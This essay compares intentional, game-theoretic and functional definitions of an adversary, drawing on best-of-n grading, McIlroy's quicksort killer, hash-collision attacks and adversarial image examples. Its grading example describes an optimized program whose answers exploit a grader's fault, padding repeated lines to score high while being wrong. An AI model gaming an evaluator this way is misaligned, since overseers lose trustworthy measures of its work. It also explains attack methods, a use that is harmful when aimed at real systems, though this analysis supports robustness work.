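# What counts as an adversary when a search process beats a test

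## Three definitions of an adversary, and what a search process does

In computing, statistics and machine learning, an adversary is whatever a method has to withstand. For a cryptographer, it may be a thief who wants to read a message. For someone analysing an algorithm, it may be an imaginary opponent, a mathematical device that always supplies the hardest input. Only the thief has plans, but this difference can usually be ignored. It becomes awkward when a procedure searches many possibilities and returns one that beats a test, although nobody involved wanted the test beaten.

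Suppose a program writes 1,000 answers to a mathematics exercise, partly at random and with no information about how the automatic grader works. The grader scores each answer from 0 to 100, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The grader gives points for every valid step it recognises, but it mistakenly counts a step again each time the step is repeated. The winning answer scores 98, although it consists of one valid line copied forty times, followed by a wrong result. Whether the program, the rule of keeping the top answer, or the answer itself counts as an adversary depends on the definition.

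### Scores, values and two ways of searching

A search process is any procedure that generates or adjusts candidates and keeps those that score better. Natural selection is one, and so is most of what engineers call training or optimization. An evaluator is whatever scores the candidates, such as a grader, an exam or a diagnostic kit. Its number or verdict is the proxy score, U, and the property it is meant to measure is the true value, V. In the exercise, U is the grader's 98, and V is the mark a careful mathematics teacher would give, perhaps 10.

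The program in the example uses best-of-n sampling, which generates n candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest U. This can make a rare fault much more common. Suppose that, on average, one answer in 1,000 repeats a line over and over, and that such an answer outscores every ordinary one. A single draw has the fault 0.1% of the time. The best of 1,000 draws has it whenever at least one of them does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The generator is the same in both cases, so the increase comes from selection alone.

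Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single candidate, which depends on a list of numbers θ (in a neural network, its weights). At each step, the procedure calculates which small change to θ would improve the score fastest and moves θ a short distance in that direction. It is called descent because it is usually used to reduce a measure of error. If the error is −U, each step replaces θ with θ + η∇U(θ), where ∇U is the direction of steepest increase in U and η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Unlike best-of-n, gradient descent needs a score that varies smoothly with θ. Neither procedure uses V in its rule.

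### An agent with hostile aims

Security specialists use "adversary" much as everyone else does. The first definition under *adversary* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers a person, group, organization or government that "conducts or has the intent to conduct detrimental activities". Another definition in the same entry, written for devices that produce random bits for cryptography, describes "a malicious entity" whose goal is to guess or influence the output. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an adversary as an entity that attacks a system, and an attack as "an intentional act" that derives from "an intelligent threat". According to a note from the US Department of Homeland Security, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Adversary* entry, an adversary may intend harm but lack the capability to do it.

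Read literally, NIST's "conducts or has the intent" includes a company that does damage by accident, and Shirey's second sense, an entity that is a threat to a system, does not mention intention. But the core idea is clear enough to state as the intentional definition, which says that an adversary is an agent that aims to harm or defeat someone.

On a demanding account, an agent aims at an outcome when it represents the outcome, wants it, and acts because it expects the act to bring the outcome about. The philosopher Daniel Dennett requires much less. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the observer predicts from the thing's constitution and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will behave as designed, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. In the intentional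 stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this last strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a true believer, and there is nothing further to discover inside the system that would settle whether it is one.

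This standard is generous. Dennett applies the strategy to clams, thermostats, and even lightning, which an electrician once described to him as always wanting the best way to ground. One obvious way to tighten the standard is to require that ascribing an aim predict behaviour better than the other stances do. The thermostat then looks like a weak case, since anyone who knows about the switch already knows what it will do. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter test along these lines. He considers an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. A physiologist would find nothing that unites these behaviours and sets them apart from the rest of what the animal does. They have the food in common, so ascribing an aim captures a pattern that describing the mechanisms misses. A thermostat has one mechanism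 and one response, so ascribing an aim to it captures no further pattern.

The intentional stance is also limited in predicting how a system will behave in new situations, since more than one goal may fit its behavior so far. *grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong that discusses AI systems, argues that extending an ascribed goal to new situations requires additional assumptions, for instance about the system's cognitive architecture.

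### A process that selects the worst input

Mathematicians can write down an adversary without asking what it wants. A defender chooses x, something chooses u, and f(x, u) is the cost to the defender. (The lowercase u, an input or circumstance, has nothing to do with the proxy score U.) The defender's problem is

min over x of max over u of f(x, u).

The formula is the minimax rule. For each x, the inner maximization finds the u that gives the defender the largest loss, and the outer minimization then chooses the x for which that loss is smallest. On the game-theoretic definition, an adversary is any process that does the inner maximization, selecting the input worst for the defender, whatever its motive.

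The same problem can be stated without an inner player, as finding the smallest number t such that some x satisfies f(x, u) ≤ t for every permitted u. The condition "for every permitted u" replaces the adversary. Pokutta and Xu (2017), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, give both forms for robust optimization, the mathematics of finding decisions that hold up under uncertain data. They also give the minimax form for adversarial training, in which engineers train a neural network to withstand small input changes that would otherwise make it err.

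The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who in 1928 proved the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The statistician Abraham Wald brought it into the study of evidence. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), he suggested the minimax rule for statistical decisions in 1939 and by 1945 was treating such a decision as a game against Nature. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) proved several theorems about zero-sum games and used them to show that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. This picture has become standard. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game*, nature plays against the statistician, and nature's payoff is the statistician's loss.

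Wald justified treating nature as an adversary by the experimenter's ignorance, not by any hostility in nature. In a passage from 1950 that Giocoli quotes, he concedes that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but argues that an experimenter who does not know nature's choice may reasonably "behave as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk". He defended the rule cautiously, as reasonable when no probability distribution over the states of the world exists or the experimenter does not know it.

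An invented inspection problem shows the drawback of the pretence. An inspector must accept or reject a batch of shells. Accepting a bad batch carries a loss of 10, rejecting a good one carries a loss of 3, and a correct decision carries none. Under the minimax rule, the inspector rejects the batch, because this guarantees a loss of at most 3. But if 95 batches in 100 are good, the average loss is 2.85 from rejecting and only 0.5 from accepting.

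The same numbers illustrate von Neumann's theorem. If the inspector commits to a decision and nature then picks the state of the batch, the lowest cost the inspector can guarantee is 3. If nature commits first and the inspector sees its choice, the inspector always decides correctly and the cost is 0. When both sides can randomize, it no longer matters who commits first. An inspector who accepts with probability 3/13 faces an expected cost of 30/13, about 2.3, whether the batch is good or bad. If nature makes the batch bad with probability 3/13, the expected cost is again 30/13 whatever the inspector does. The calculation also illustrates a connection that Wald emphasised between the minimax rule and ordinary reasoning with probabilities. The cautious inspector acts as someone might who believed that 3 batches in 13 are bad, so in problems like this one the adversary amounts to a pessimistic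 estimate of the probabilities.

Even without motive, the definition has to say what the choice of u may depend on, and Pokutta and Xu found that writers on online learning (algorithms that decide repeatedly and learn from each outcome) had been careless about this. They call an adversary anticipatory if it can use the algorithm's random draw in the current round, and non-anticipatory if it can use only earlier rounds. Guarantees against a non-anticipatory adversary do not carry over to an anticipatory one. Their counterexample is a published method in which one side draws u partly at random and the other side replies with the x that suits that u. The method's theorem assumes an opponent that cannot see the draw, but the side choosing x does see it. In a small instance with two-dimensional choices, every round reaches the target value of 1, so according to the theorem the average of all the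 x's should come close to 1 against every u. In fact, no x can guarantee more than 0, and the average guarantees no more than −1/5.

### A system kept because it passes

The remaining definition comes from the philosophy of biology, where the question is what it means to say that the heart is for pumping blood. Hearts also generate pressure waves, and on the causal-role account this too is a function if it contributes to the workings of a larger system. On the selected-effects account, as The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains it, an effect is a function only if selection kept the trait because of that effect. Pumping qualifies because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left descendants, while the pressure waves were a by-product of the pumping.

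Larry Wright gave an early version in the 1970s, roughly that the function of a thing is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Godfrey-Smith, adapting a case from Christopher Boorse, shows that this is too broad. Suppose a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger rock, and the current would wash the small rock away without the larger one on top. Holding up the larger rock explains why the small one is there, so on Wright's analysis that is its function, which seems absurd.

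Ruth Millikan requires a history of copying and selection. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) says that an item has a "proper function" F, very roughly, if it is a reproduction of earlier items that did F, and it exists because they did F. (An item made by a device that has its own function can inherit a function from the device, as many artifacts do.) The small rock is not a copy of anything, so it has no proper function. Function in this account depends entirely on history, and Millikan openly accepts the results. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. If scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function, however well it pumped.

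The theory does not require intentions, and Millikan applies it to words, customs and tools as well as organs. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, similarly define deception by its function of causing a misinformative state, and do not require the deceiver to intend anything or the victim to lose by it. An adversary can be defined functionally in the same way, as a system that exists or persists because it passes an evaluator while lacking the true value.

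This definition depends on the word "because". Poor work often passes tests for ordinary reasons, such as a low pass mark, and calling all of it adversarial would stretch the term. One way to check is to imagine repairing the evaluator so that U tracks V, while leaving everything else the same. If the system would then disappear, it depended on the gap between U and V.

### High scores, low values, and what selection keeps

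Saying that a search process "works against" its evaluator can refer to three different things: maximizing U, minimizing V, and being kept because U is high while V is low. Four of the 1,000 answers are enough to show the differences. Suppose the grader's owner will use any answer that scores 90 or more.

| Answer | Contents | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A full and nearly perfect solution | 92 | 95 |
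| B | One valid line forty times, wrong result | 98 | 10 |
| C | One trivial line thirty times, no result | 91 | 5 |
| D | A blank page | 0 | 0 |

Best-of-n returns B, the answer with the highest U. A process that minimized V would return D, the blank page, which does the owner little harm because the grader rejects it. An opponent who wanted to hurt the owner would submit C, the worst of the answers that pass. If the program had never happened to copy a line, B and C would be missing from the batch, and the same best-of-n rule would return A, which would delight the owner. A process that minimized V would never return A.

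The formula for a small gradient step shows the same difference. A step that raises U changes V by approximately η∇U·∇V. This is positive where the directions that raise U and V broadly agree, so the search also improves the true value there, and negative where they conflict. Maximizing U therefore helps in some regions and harms in others, and people usually build the evaluator hoping to stay in the regions where it helps. A process that stepped in the direction of −∇V would instead change V by about −η|∇V|², which is negative wherever ∇V is nonzero.

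Being kept is also different, because it is a fact about a candidate and its past. The owner has B rather than any of the other 999 answers because the grader counted one line forty times. If that fault were repaired, B would drop far down the list. A does not depend on any such fault.

Under the intentional definition, nothing in the example was an adversary. The program had no information about the fault, so it could not have aimed at it. The rule of keeping the top answer comes a little closer under Dennett's standard, because "it wants the highest score" predicts its choice every time. But a description of the rule predicts the same choices and is shorter, so under Bennett's test, saying that the rule wants something would add nothing. The more serious obstacle is that wanting a high score is not wanting to harm or defeat anyone, and the rule would have returned A just as readily. A student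 who knew of the fault and submitted the same forty lines to get an undeserved mark would count as an adversary, even though the page, U and V would be identical.

The game-theoretic definition concerns how the answer was selected. Let the owner's loss be 100 − V for an answer that passes and, for simplicity, zero for one that fails. The worst input is then C, with a loss of 95, but best-of-n picked B, with a loss of 90. So the search was not the maximizer in the formula, though it came close. Planning for a maximizer might still have helped the owner. A grader that provably gave 90 or more only to answers with a V of at least 80 would have been safe from both B and C, since a guarantee for every input covers whatever input a search finds. As with the shells, this would have a drawback if a grader that strict also rejected answers like A.

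By the functional definition, answer B is an adversary, but the search that found it is not. B persists because it passes without having the true value, and the definition requires nothing more. Millikan's conditions are harder to meet. The copied line got into B by chance, not in imitation of anything, and in that respect B resembles the accidental double. But suppose the developers train the program on its winning answers, and after a few rounds it routinely copies lines. The later answers contain copied lines because earlier ones scored well with them, and the purpose of the copying is now to earn points from the grader's fault.

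## A program that builds the worst input for a sorting routine

In the grading example, the search came close to the worst answer although nothing in its rule required a bad one. By contrast, McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, published a page of code designed to construct bad inputs for quicksort, one of the most widely used methods for sorting a list.

### Why quicksort is usually fast

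Quicksort picks one item in the list, the pivot, and compares every other item with it. It puts smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other, then repeats the procedure on each side. A pass over n items takes n − 1 comparisons. If the pivots fall near the middle, each pass roughly halves the lists, so sorting takes about log₂ n rounds of roughly n comparisons each, or about 20 million comparisons for a million items. If every pivot is the smallest item left, each pass removes only the pivot, and the total is (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 500 billion for a million items.

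How easily this happens depends on how the routine picks its pivots. If it always takes the first item, an already sorted list is the worst possible input. Library routines therefore tend to use the middle item, or the median of the first, middle and last.

Data that nobody arranged to be difficult can still trigger a sorting routine's bad case. *Re-engineering a qsort function (part 3)* (raygard, 2022) describes a 2006 complaint from a user of the PostgreSQL database about a sort that had become extremely slow. Developer Tom Lane traced the problem to a shortcut in a routine from the BSD family of operating systems. Whenever a pass swapped no items, the routine switched to insertion sort, which is quick on nearly sorted lists but can need about n²/2 comparisons on others. In this user's data, it switched on a stretch of 736,357 items.

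### Making up the list during the sort

The C programming language's standard sorting routine, qsort, orders items using only the results of a comparison function, which the user must supply and which compares two items at a time. McIlroy's program supplies a comparison function that makes up its results while the sort is running.

Every item starts out undecided, which McIlroy calls "gas". When qsort compares two undecided items, the program freezes one of them by giving it the lowest unused number, starting from 0. An undecided item counts as larger than a frozen one, and two frozen items compare by their numbers. The answers never contradict each other, because an item that freezes later gets a higher number. When the sort ends, the program has a real list that fits every answer it gave.

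To slow the routine down, the program has to freeze the pivot early in each pass. The pivot then counts as smaller than every undecided item, so nearly everything lands on the high side and the next pass is almost as long as the last. The program can't see which item qsort is using as the pivot, so it guesses the item that was most recently left undecided after a comparison. When qsort compares two undecided items, the program freezes the guessed item if it is one of them, and otherwise the second item in the call. The pivot takes part in every comparison of a pass, so even if the first guess is wrong, the program freezes the pivot by the second comparison between two undecided items.

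Four items are enough to show this. Suppose a simple quicksort uses the first item as its pivot and passes the pivot as the second argument in each comparison call.

| Comparison | Item frozen | Answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B with A (pivot) | A | B is larger | 0 | ? | ? | ? |
| C with A (pivot) | none | C is larger | 0 | ? | ? | ? |
| D with A (pivot) | none | D is larger | 0 | ? | ? | ? |
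| C with B (pivot) | B | C is larger | 0 | 1 | ? | ? |
| D with B (pivot) | none | D is larger | 0 | 1 | ? | ? |
| D with C (pivot) | D | D is smaller | 0 | 1 | ? | 2 |

C is left over and takes the top number, so the list is 0, 1, 3, 2. The routine made six comparisons, the most it can need for four items. A well-placed first pivot would have reduced the total to four. In the last comparison the candidate was D, so the program froze the wrong item, but this made no difference with only two items left.

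### What the program does to real routines

McIlroy ran the program against four versions of qsort. The Digital Unix version, which takes the middle item as its pivot, needed n²/4 comparisons. This is about half the maximum, because each pass froze two items instead of one. A routine that used the median of three did no better. Finding the median freezes two items. One goes to the low side and the other becomes the pivot, so the high side again shrinks by two per pass. Jon Bentley's version examines more items before choosing a pivot. Its high side shrinks by about six per pass, which held the count to 0.088n². The fourth, from a Windows version of the gcc compiler, needed about 0.097n².

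The developers of the OpenBSD operating system keep the program as a test. A comment in their *antiqsort.c* lists how many comparisons the program forces for 4,096 items, where n log₂ n is 49,152.

| Sorting method | Comparisons | Multiple of n log₂ n |
|---|---|---|
| Quicksort with random pivots | 8,388,649 | 171 |
| Bentley and McIlroy's quicksort | 1,645,585 | 33 |
| Introsort | 151,580 | 3.1 |
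| Heapsort | 48,233 | 0.98 |

The attack depends on a few features that nearly all quicksorts share, including that they choose each pivot using only a small, fixed number of comparisons. *A numerical analysis of Quicksort* (2015) reports the results of running the program on five versions of quicksort. In the two versions where choosing a pivot takes a number of comparisons proportional to n, the number of items being sorted, the total number of comparisons grew much more slowly than n².

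The program is harmless against insertion sort, which takes the items one by one and compares each with the sorted items before it, starting with the nearest. The program always answers that the new item is larger, so it builds a sorted list, and the routine finishes after n − 1 comparisons, the fewest any sorting method can use.

### When random pivots help

Random pivots did worst, although textbooks recommend them as a defence against bad inputs. Stanford's lecture notes *Randomized Algorithms and Quicksort* (2026) prove that, for any list, quicksort with random pivots needs on average at most 2n ln n comparisons, which is about 68,000 for 4,096 items.

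The proof starts with two items, the i-th and the j-th smallest. If the routine draws a pivot that lies between them in size, they go to different sides and are never compared. They are compared only if one of them is the first pivot drawn from the block that runs from the i-th to the j-th smallest item. The block has j − i + 1 members, each equally likely to be drawn first, so the probability is 2/(j − i + 1). Adding this up over all pairs gives at most 2n ln n expected comparisons. The argument holds for any arrangement of the list, as long as the list is fixed before the routine draws its pivots. McIlroy's program fixes the list afterwards, making whichever item the routine draws one of the smallest.

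*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) provides terms for this difference. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but must choose all its requests in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's answers to the earlier ones. If the algorithm is deterministic, the two are equally strong, because the oblivious adversary can work out every answer beforehand. If the algorithm is randomized, the adaptive adversary can be much stronger.

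Their example is a computer that can hold K pages of data in fast memory and has to fetch any other page from slower memory. Every deterministic rule for deciding which page to discard can be made to fetch K times as many pages as the best plan made with full knowledge of the requests. Against an oblivious adversary, a randomized rule can reduce this factor to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, or about 5.2 when K is 100. But they prove that randomization gains nothing against the strongest kind of adaptive adversary, which sees every answer and may compare the algorithm's number of fetches with that of the best plan in hindsight.

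The same distinction resolves a disagreement about sorting. McIlroy wrote that the program works even if the routine picks its pivots at random. Muqaddas (2015), in *Triple State QuickSort*, objected that the killer list has no effect once the random number generator has moved on, unless someone restarts it from the same seed. Both are right, because fresh random pivots defeat a finished list, which is an oblivious adversary, but not the running program, which is an adaptive one.

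### Before or after the draw

"Adaptive" doesn't specify whether the adversary moves before or after the current random draw. If an opponent could see all earlier pivots and rearrange the undecided items, but had to commit to their order before the routine drew the next pivot, each pivot would still be equally likely to have any rank in its sublist, and the average would stay at or below 2n ln n. McIlroy's program slows the routine by waiting until the pivot is drawn. If each pass counts as a round, the program is what Pokutta and Xu call anticipatory, because its choices depend on the draw in the current round. They point out that the usual adaptive adversary of online learning is not anticipatory, since it sees only the results of earlier rounds.

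Their counterexample to a published theorem also depends on the replying side seeing the draw. The drawn pair of numbers u comes from a triangle with corners (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 1), and the reply x comes from a triangle with corners (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0). The score is u₁x₁ + u₂x₂. The best reply to (1, 1) or (2, 1) is (0, 1), which scores 1, and the best reply to (−1, −1) is (−2, −1), which scores 3. The average of the replies therefore lies on the line between (0, 1) and (−2, −1). According to the theorem, this average should score close to 1 against every u, but even the best point on the line, (−0.4, 0.6), scores −0.2 against both (−1, −1) and (2, 1). Replying (0, 0) every time would have been better, since it scores 0 against every u.

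Pokutta and Xu add that, as a rule of thumb, deterministic learning algorithms with a guarantee against adversaries keep it even if the adversary is anticipatory, while those that inherently need randomness lose it. One of their examples is a forecaster that weights experts by their past success. If it predicts the weighted average, it makes no random choice that an adversary could anticipate. But if it follows a single expert, chosen at random in proportion to the weights, the usual proof fails once the outcome can depend on which expert it chose.

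### The same input with a motive

Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed how an attacker can slow down a hash table, a structure that programs use to find stored items quickly. A hash function assigns each item to a numbered bucket. Adding an item takes very little time when the items are spread evenly across the buckets. But if all n items land in one bucket, the program may have to scan the whole bucket for each new item, and the total work grows as n².

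With b buckets and n random items, the probability that all the items land in the same bucket is (1/b)ⁿ⁻¹, which is practically zero. But someone who knows the hash function can choose items that collide, and many servers store whatever strangers send them. In one test, Crosby and Wallach chose about 90,000 strings that collide in one version of the programming language Perl, and that version took almost two hours to store them. Like McIlroy's lists, the strings were bad only for a particular target, and another version of Perl with a different hash function needed less than two seconds.

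Crosby and Wallach recommend universal hashing, in which the program picks its hash function at random from a family where any two given items rarely collide. This works for the same reason random pivots do, but only while the attacker cannot find out which function the program picked. They also mention data structures whose time bounds hold for every input.

Heapsort offers that kind of guarantee for sorting. It needs on the order of n log n steps for any list, so its users need not ask whether a list came from an attacker or an unlucky customer. But it is slower than quicksort on most lists. Musser's *Introspective Sorting and Selection Algorithms* presents introsort, which avoids most of this slowdown. Introsort begins as quicksort but counts the levels of splitting, and if the count reaches about 2 log₂ n, it switches to heapsort for the remaining items. For 4,096 items the limit is 24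 levels. Each level takes at most 4,096 comparisons, so the 24 levels take at most about 98,000. Heapsort adds about 48,000, and together these account for most of the 151,580 in the table. OpenBSD adopted introsort in May 2017. A developer of the GNU C library, writing on Sourceware (2018), was still undecided between random pivots, which make n log n very likely, and a slower method that guarantees it.

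### Three verdicts on McIlroy's program

The program does not qualify under the intentional definition. Someone who thought it wanted to slow down sorting would correctly predict its effect on quicksort but predict the opposite of its effect on insertion sort, while someone who applied its rules for freezing items would get both right. McIlroy did want to expose weaknesses in sorting routines, one of which was partly his own work, but hardly to harm anyone. His program now helps programmers find faults. Levy, in *sort*, rewrote a version of it for the Go programming language as a test that fails if a sort makes too many comparisons. An attacker who sends colliding strings to a server, however, is an adversary in the full sense.

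The program fits the game-theoretic definition much better, with the number of comparisons as the defender's loss. It found the true maximum for the four items. Against Digital Unix it forced only about half the comparisons that quicksort can be made to need, and McIlroy warns that the counts come from one particular adversary and may fall short of the worst case. The program is an adversary only to quicksort, since it gives insertion sort the best possible list. The PostgreSQL user's data were not an adversary, because no process had selected them for being slow to sort.

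The functional definition does not apply either, because programmers keep the program for doing what they want, not for passing a test undeservedly. The BSD shortcut is a more plausible candidate. In raygard's benchmarks without the bad cases, FreeBSD's routine took 91 seconds with the shortcut and 99 without it. In a set that included the bad cases, it took 37 seconds with the shortcut and 5 without it. Anyone who ran only the first set would have kept the shortcut. Smørgrav (2025), in *libc*, removed it from FreeBSD in August 2025 and attributed it to a misreading of a textbook by Donald Knuth. That explains how the shortcut got in, but it would count as an adversary only if it stayed because of favourable benchmarks, and neither raygard nor Smørgrav gives evidence of that.

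## Images altered to fool a classifier

McIlroy's program built its bad lists by controlling the answers that quicksort received. Image classifiers allow a more direct method. A neural network's error changes smoothly with its input, so anyone who has the weights can calculate which small change to an image would increase the error fastest. Researchers call the resulting images adversarial examples, but have never agreed on what makes the images adversarial.

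### Following the gradient to a mistake

A classifier takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and gives each possible label a probability. Its loss L(θ, x, y) is large when it gives the correct label, y, a low probability. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss. An attack does the reverse, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the image to increase the loss. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and takes a single step:

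x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL shows how the loss responds to a small increase in each pixel value. The method raises the values whose increase would raise the loss and lowers the others, all by the same small amount ε. If ε is 4/255, no value changes by more than 1.6% of its range.

Such small changes can matter because they add up. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If each value moves by 4/255 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by about 23.6. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 0.06. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks, though not simple weighted sums, behave enough like them for the method to work.

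In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image that maximized a network's prediction error. They found hardly perceptible changes that made the network misclassify images. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the image.

The obvious defence is to train on altered images. In the 2014 experiments, a network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images altered by the one-step method, but only 17.9% after training on such images. Adding random noise during training barely helped, and the error stayed at 86% or more. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger search called projected gradient descent. It takes many small steps, and after each one it brings any pixel value that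 differs from the original by more than ε back within that limit. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, still labelled 46% of the images correctly under this attack.

Defenses have improved since then, but slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models from the RobustBench leaderboard, the newest from 2024, with undefended ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of images correctly when a standard set of four attack methods may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. On unaltered images it gets 93.6% right, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, is harder. The four robust classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) get 71% to 80% right on unaltered images and 42% to 62% under attack, even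 with changes limited to 4/255.

### The same code, run by two people

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The change need not be small, and there need not be an original image. He counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, because he went looking for a strange setting that would confuse a classifier. The attempt doesn't have to succeed either. If it did, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, say these inputs are called adversarial "because they are generated by an adversary".

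Mądry and his co-authors fix a set of permitted changes, usually those that move no pixel value by more than ε, and search for the one that produces the largest loss. This requires no human attacker, though they call the search algorithms "adversaries". They then train the classifier to make this largest loss, averaged over the images, as small as possible. This is a minimax problem in which the defender chooses the weights and the opponent chooses the change to each image. The 2014 paper had combined intent with the worst case, calling the changes "intentionally worst-case".

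Suppose a fraudster runs projected gradient descent on a photograph so that a bank's classifier will accept it as someone else's face. An engineer at the bank runs the same program on the same photograph with the same weights and gets an identical file. Under the game-theoretic definition, the search is an adversary in both cases if it finds the worst permitted change. Under the intentional definition, only the fraudster is an adversary. Goodfellow's wording is a little looser, because he meant no harm with the apple. If "attacker" is only a role, the engineer can also be an attacker.

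In adversarial training, engineers run this kind of search against their own network. For each batch of images, their program finds the changes that most increase the current network's error and adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. It then searches again using the new weights. The search adapts to the network as McIlroy's program adapts to each pivot, but here the defender runs the search and benefits from it.

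A search may not find the worst possible change to an image. The one-step method does find it for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. It raised the error rate of one such classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, there is usually no way to check whether a search has found the worst change. Mądry and colleagues started their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were always close together. They concluded that attacks using only gradients were unlikely to do much better, though they could not rule out an isolated change that was far worse. Defenders who relied on weaker searches have often overestimated their defences, and by 2018 later attacks had shown that at least 18 published defences were less robust than reported.

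### Games that no real attacker plays

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that most papers on defences claimed to improve security but studied a game that matched no real attacker. In this game, which the paper traces through more than fifty others, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the classifier errs.

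"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) reports looking for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and finding none. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture, because the viewers won't mind. A spammer designs an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble.

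Gilmer and his co-authors wanted researchers to state the attacker's goal, since causing any error is easier than causing a particular one. They also wanted researchers to state what the attacker knows, which can range from every weight in the network to only its replies to a few queries. The permitted actions also vary. Some attackers must preserve an image's content, some need only avoid suspicion, and some can submit anything.

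Their last question, who moves first, matters most for a search process. If the attacker's procedure ignores the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs, however clever it is. The defender can collect samples and train on them, much as fresh random pivots defeat a killer list prepared in advance. Goodfellow gives the example of text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words websites use to keep out automated visitors. The website moves first, and programs have been able to read the words since 2013. But if the attacker calculates each change from the defender's finished weights, the defender has no fixed distribution to learn. Many methods for detecting adversarial images failed once attackers took the detector into account.

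But the defender needs time to use this advantage. A change that fools one network often fools others, so an attacker can prepare images on a substitute network and do damage until the defender has gathered enough of these images to retrain.

An attacker may be able to fool a classifier without altering any images. Gilmer and his co-authors describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they reduce the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images.

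### Looking for the worst case anyway

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, agree that small changes to pixels are a poor model of real threats, but give two reasons for studying them that do not depend on attackers. First, random testing misses rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, while a search for the worst case may find it quickly. Second, these errors reveal a large gap between people and machines, because a network that matches people on ordinary photographs can do worse than guessing on slightly altered ones. They add that a classifier which cannot withstand small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, so the test is useful even though passing it proves little about security.

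The disagreement here is smaller than it may seem, because Gilmer and colleagues exempted work with other motives from their criticism and considered errors found by optimization worth removing. But the argument from rare failures is limited, because finding a failure by search doesn't show how often it will happen. In the weighted-sum example, the damage required 150,528 values to move in the right directions together, which would practically never happen with random noise.

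The experiment by Reznik and colleagues is a search of this kind that involves no attacker. Their program adjusted the inputs to an image generator until two robust classifiers confidently gave the same picture different labels. It produced 1,008 such pictures, and 60 people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used matched people's choices about half the time, from 48.6% to 51.3%. The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers disagreed on every picture and each choice therefore matched exactly one of them, but the narrow range shows that none of the four was closer to human judgment than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so training against small changes had evidently not taught the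 models to classify the pictures as people do.

### Attackers with goals, and attacks without limits

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), stays close to the intentional definition. It sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. Goals include disrupting a service, making it perform badly and extracting private information, while capabilities include control over the training data and permission to query the model. The taxonomy describes attacks that disrupt a service or make it perform badly as "deliberate interference", and it excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy.

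The game-theoretic definition becomes relevant in testing. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. The taxonomy calls this a very strong assumption and says the main reason to study such attacks is to test systems against worst-case adversaries.

Examples of real attacks support the complaint about unrealistic games. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimization. They were adversaries in the intentional sense, but hardly in the game-theoretic one, since nothing suggests that they found the worst input. A phishing page that stays in use because the detector lets it through also fits the functional definition.

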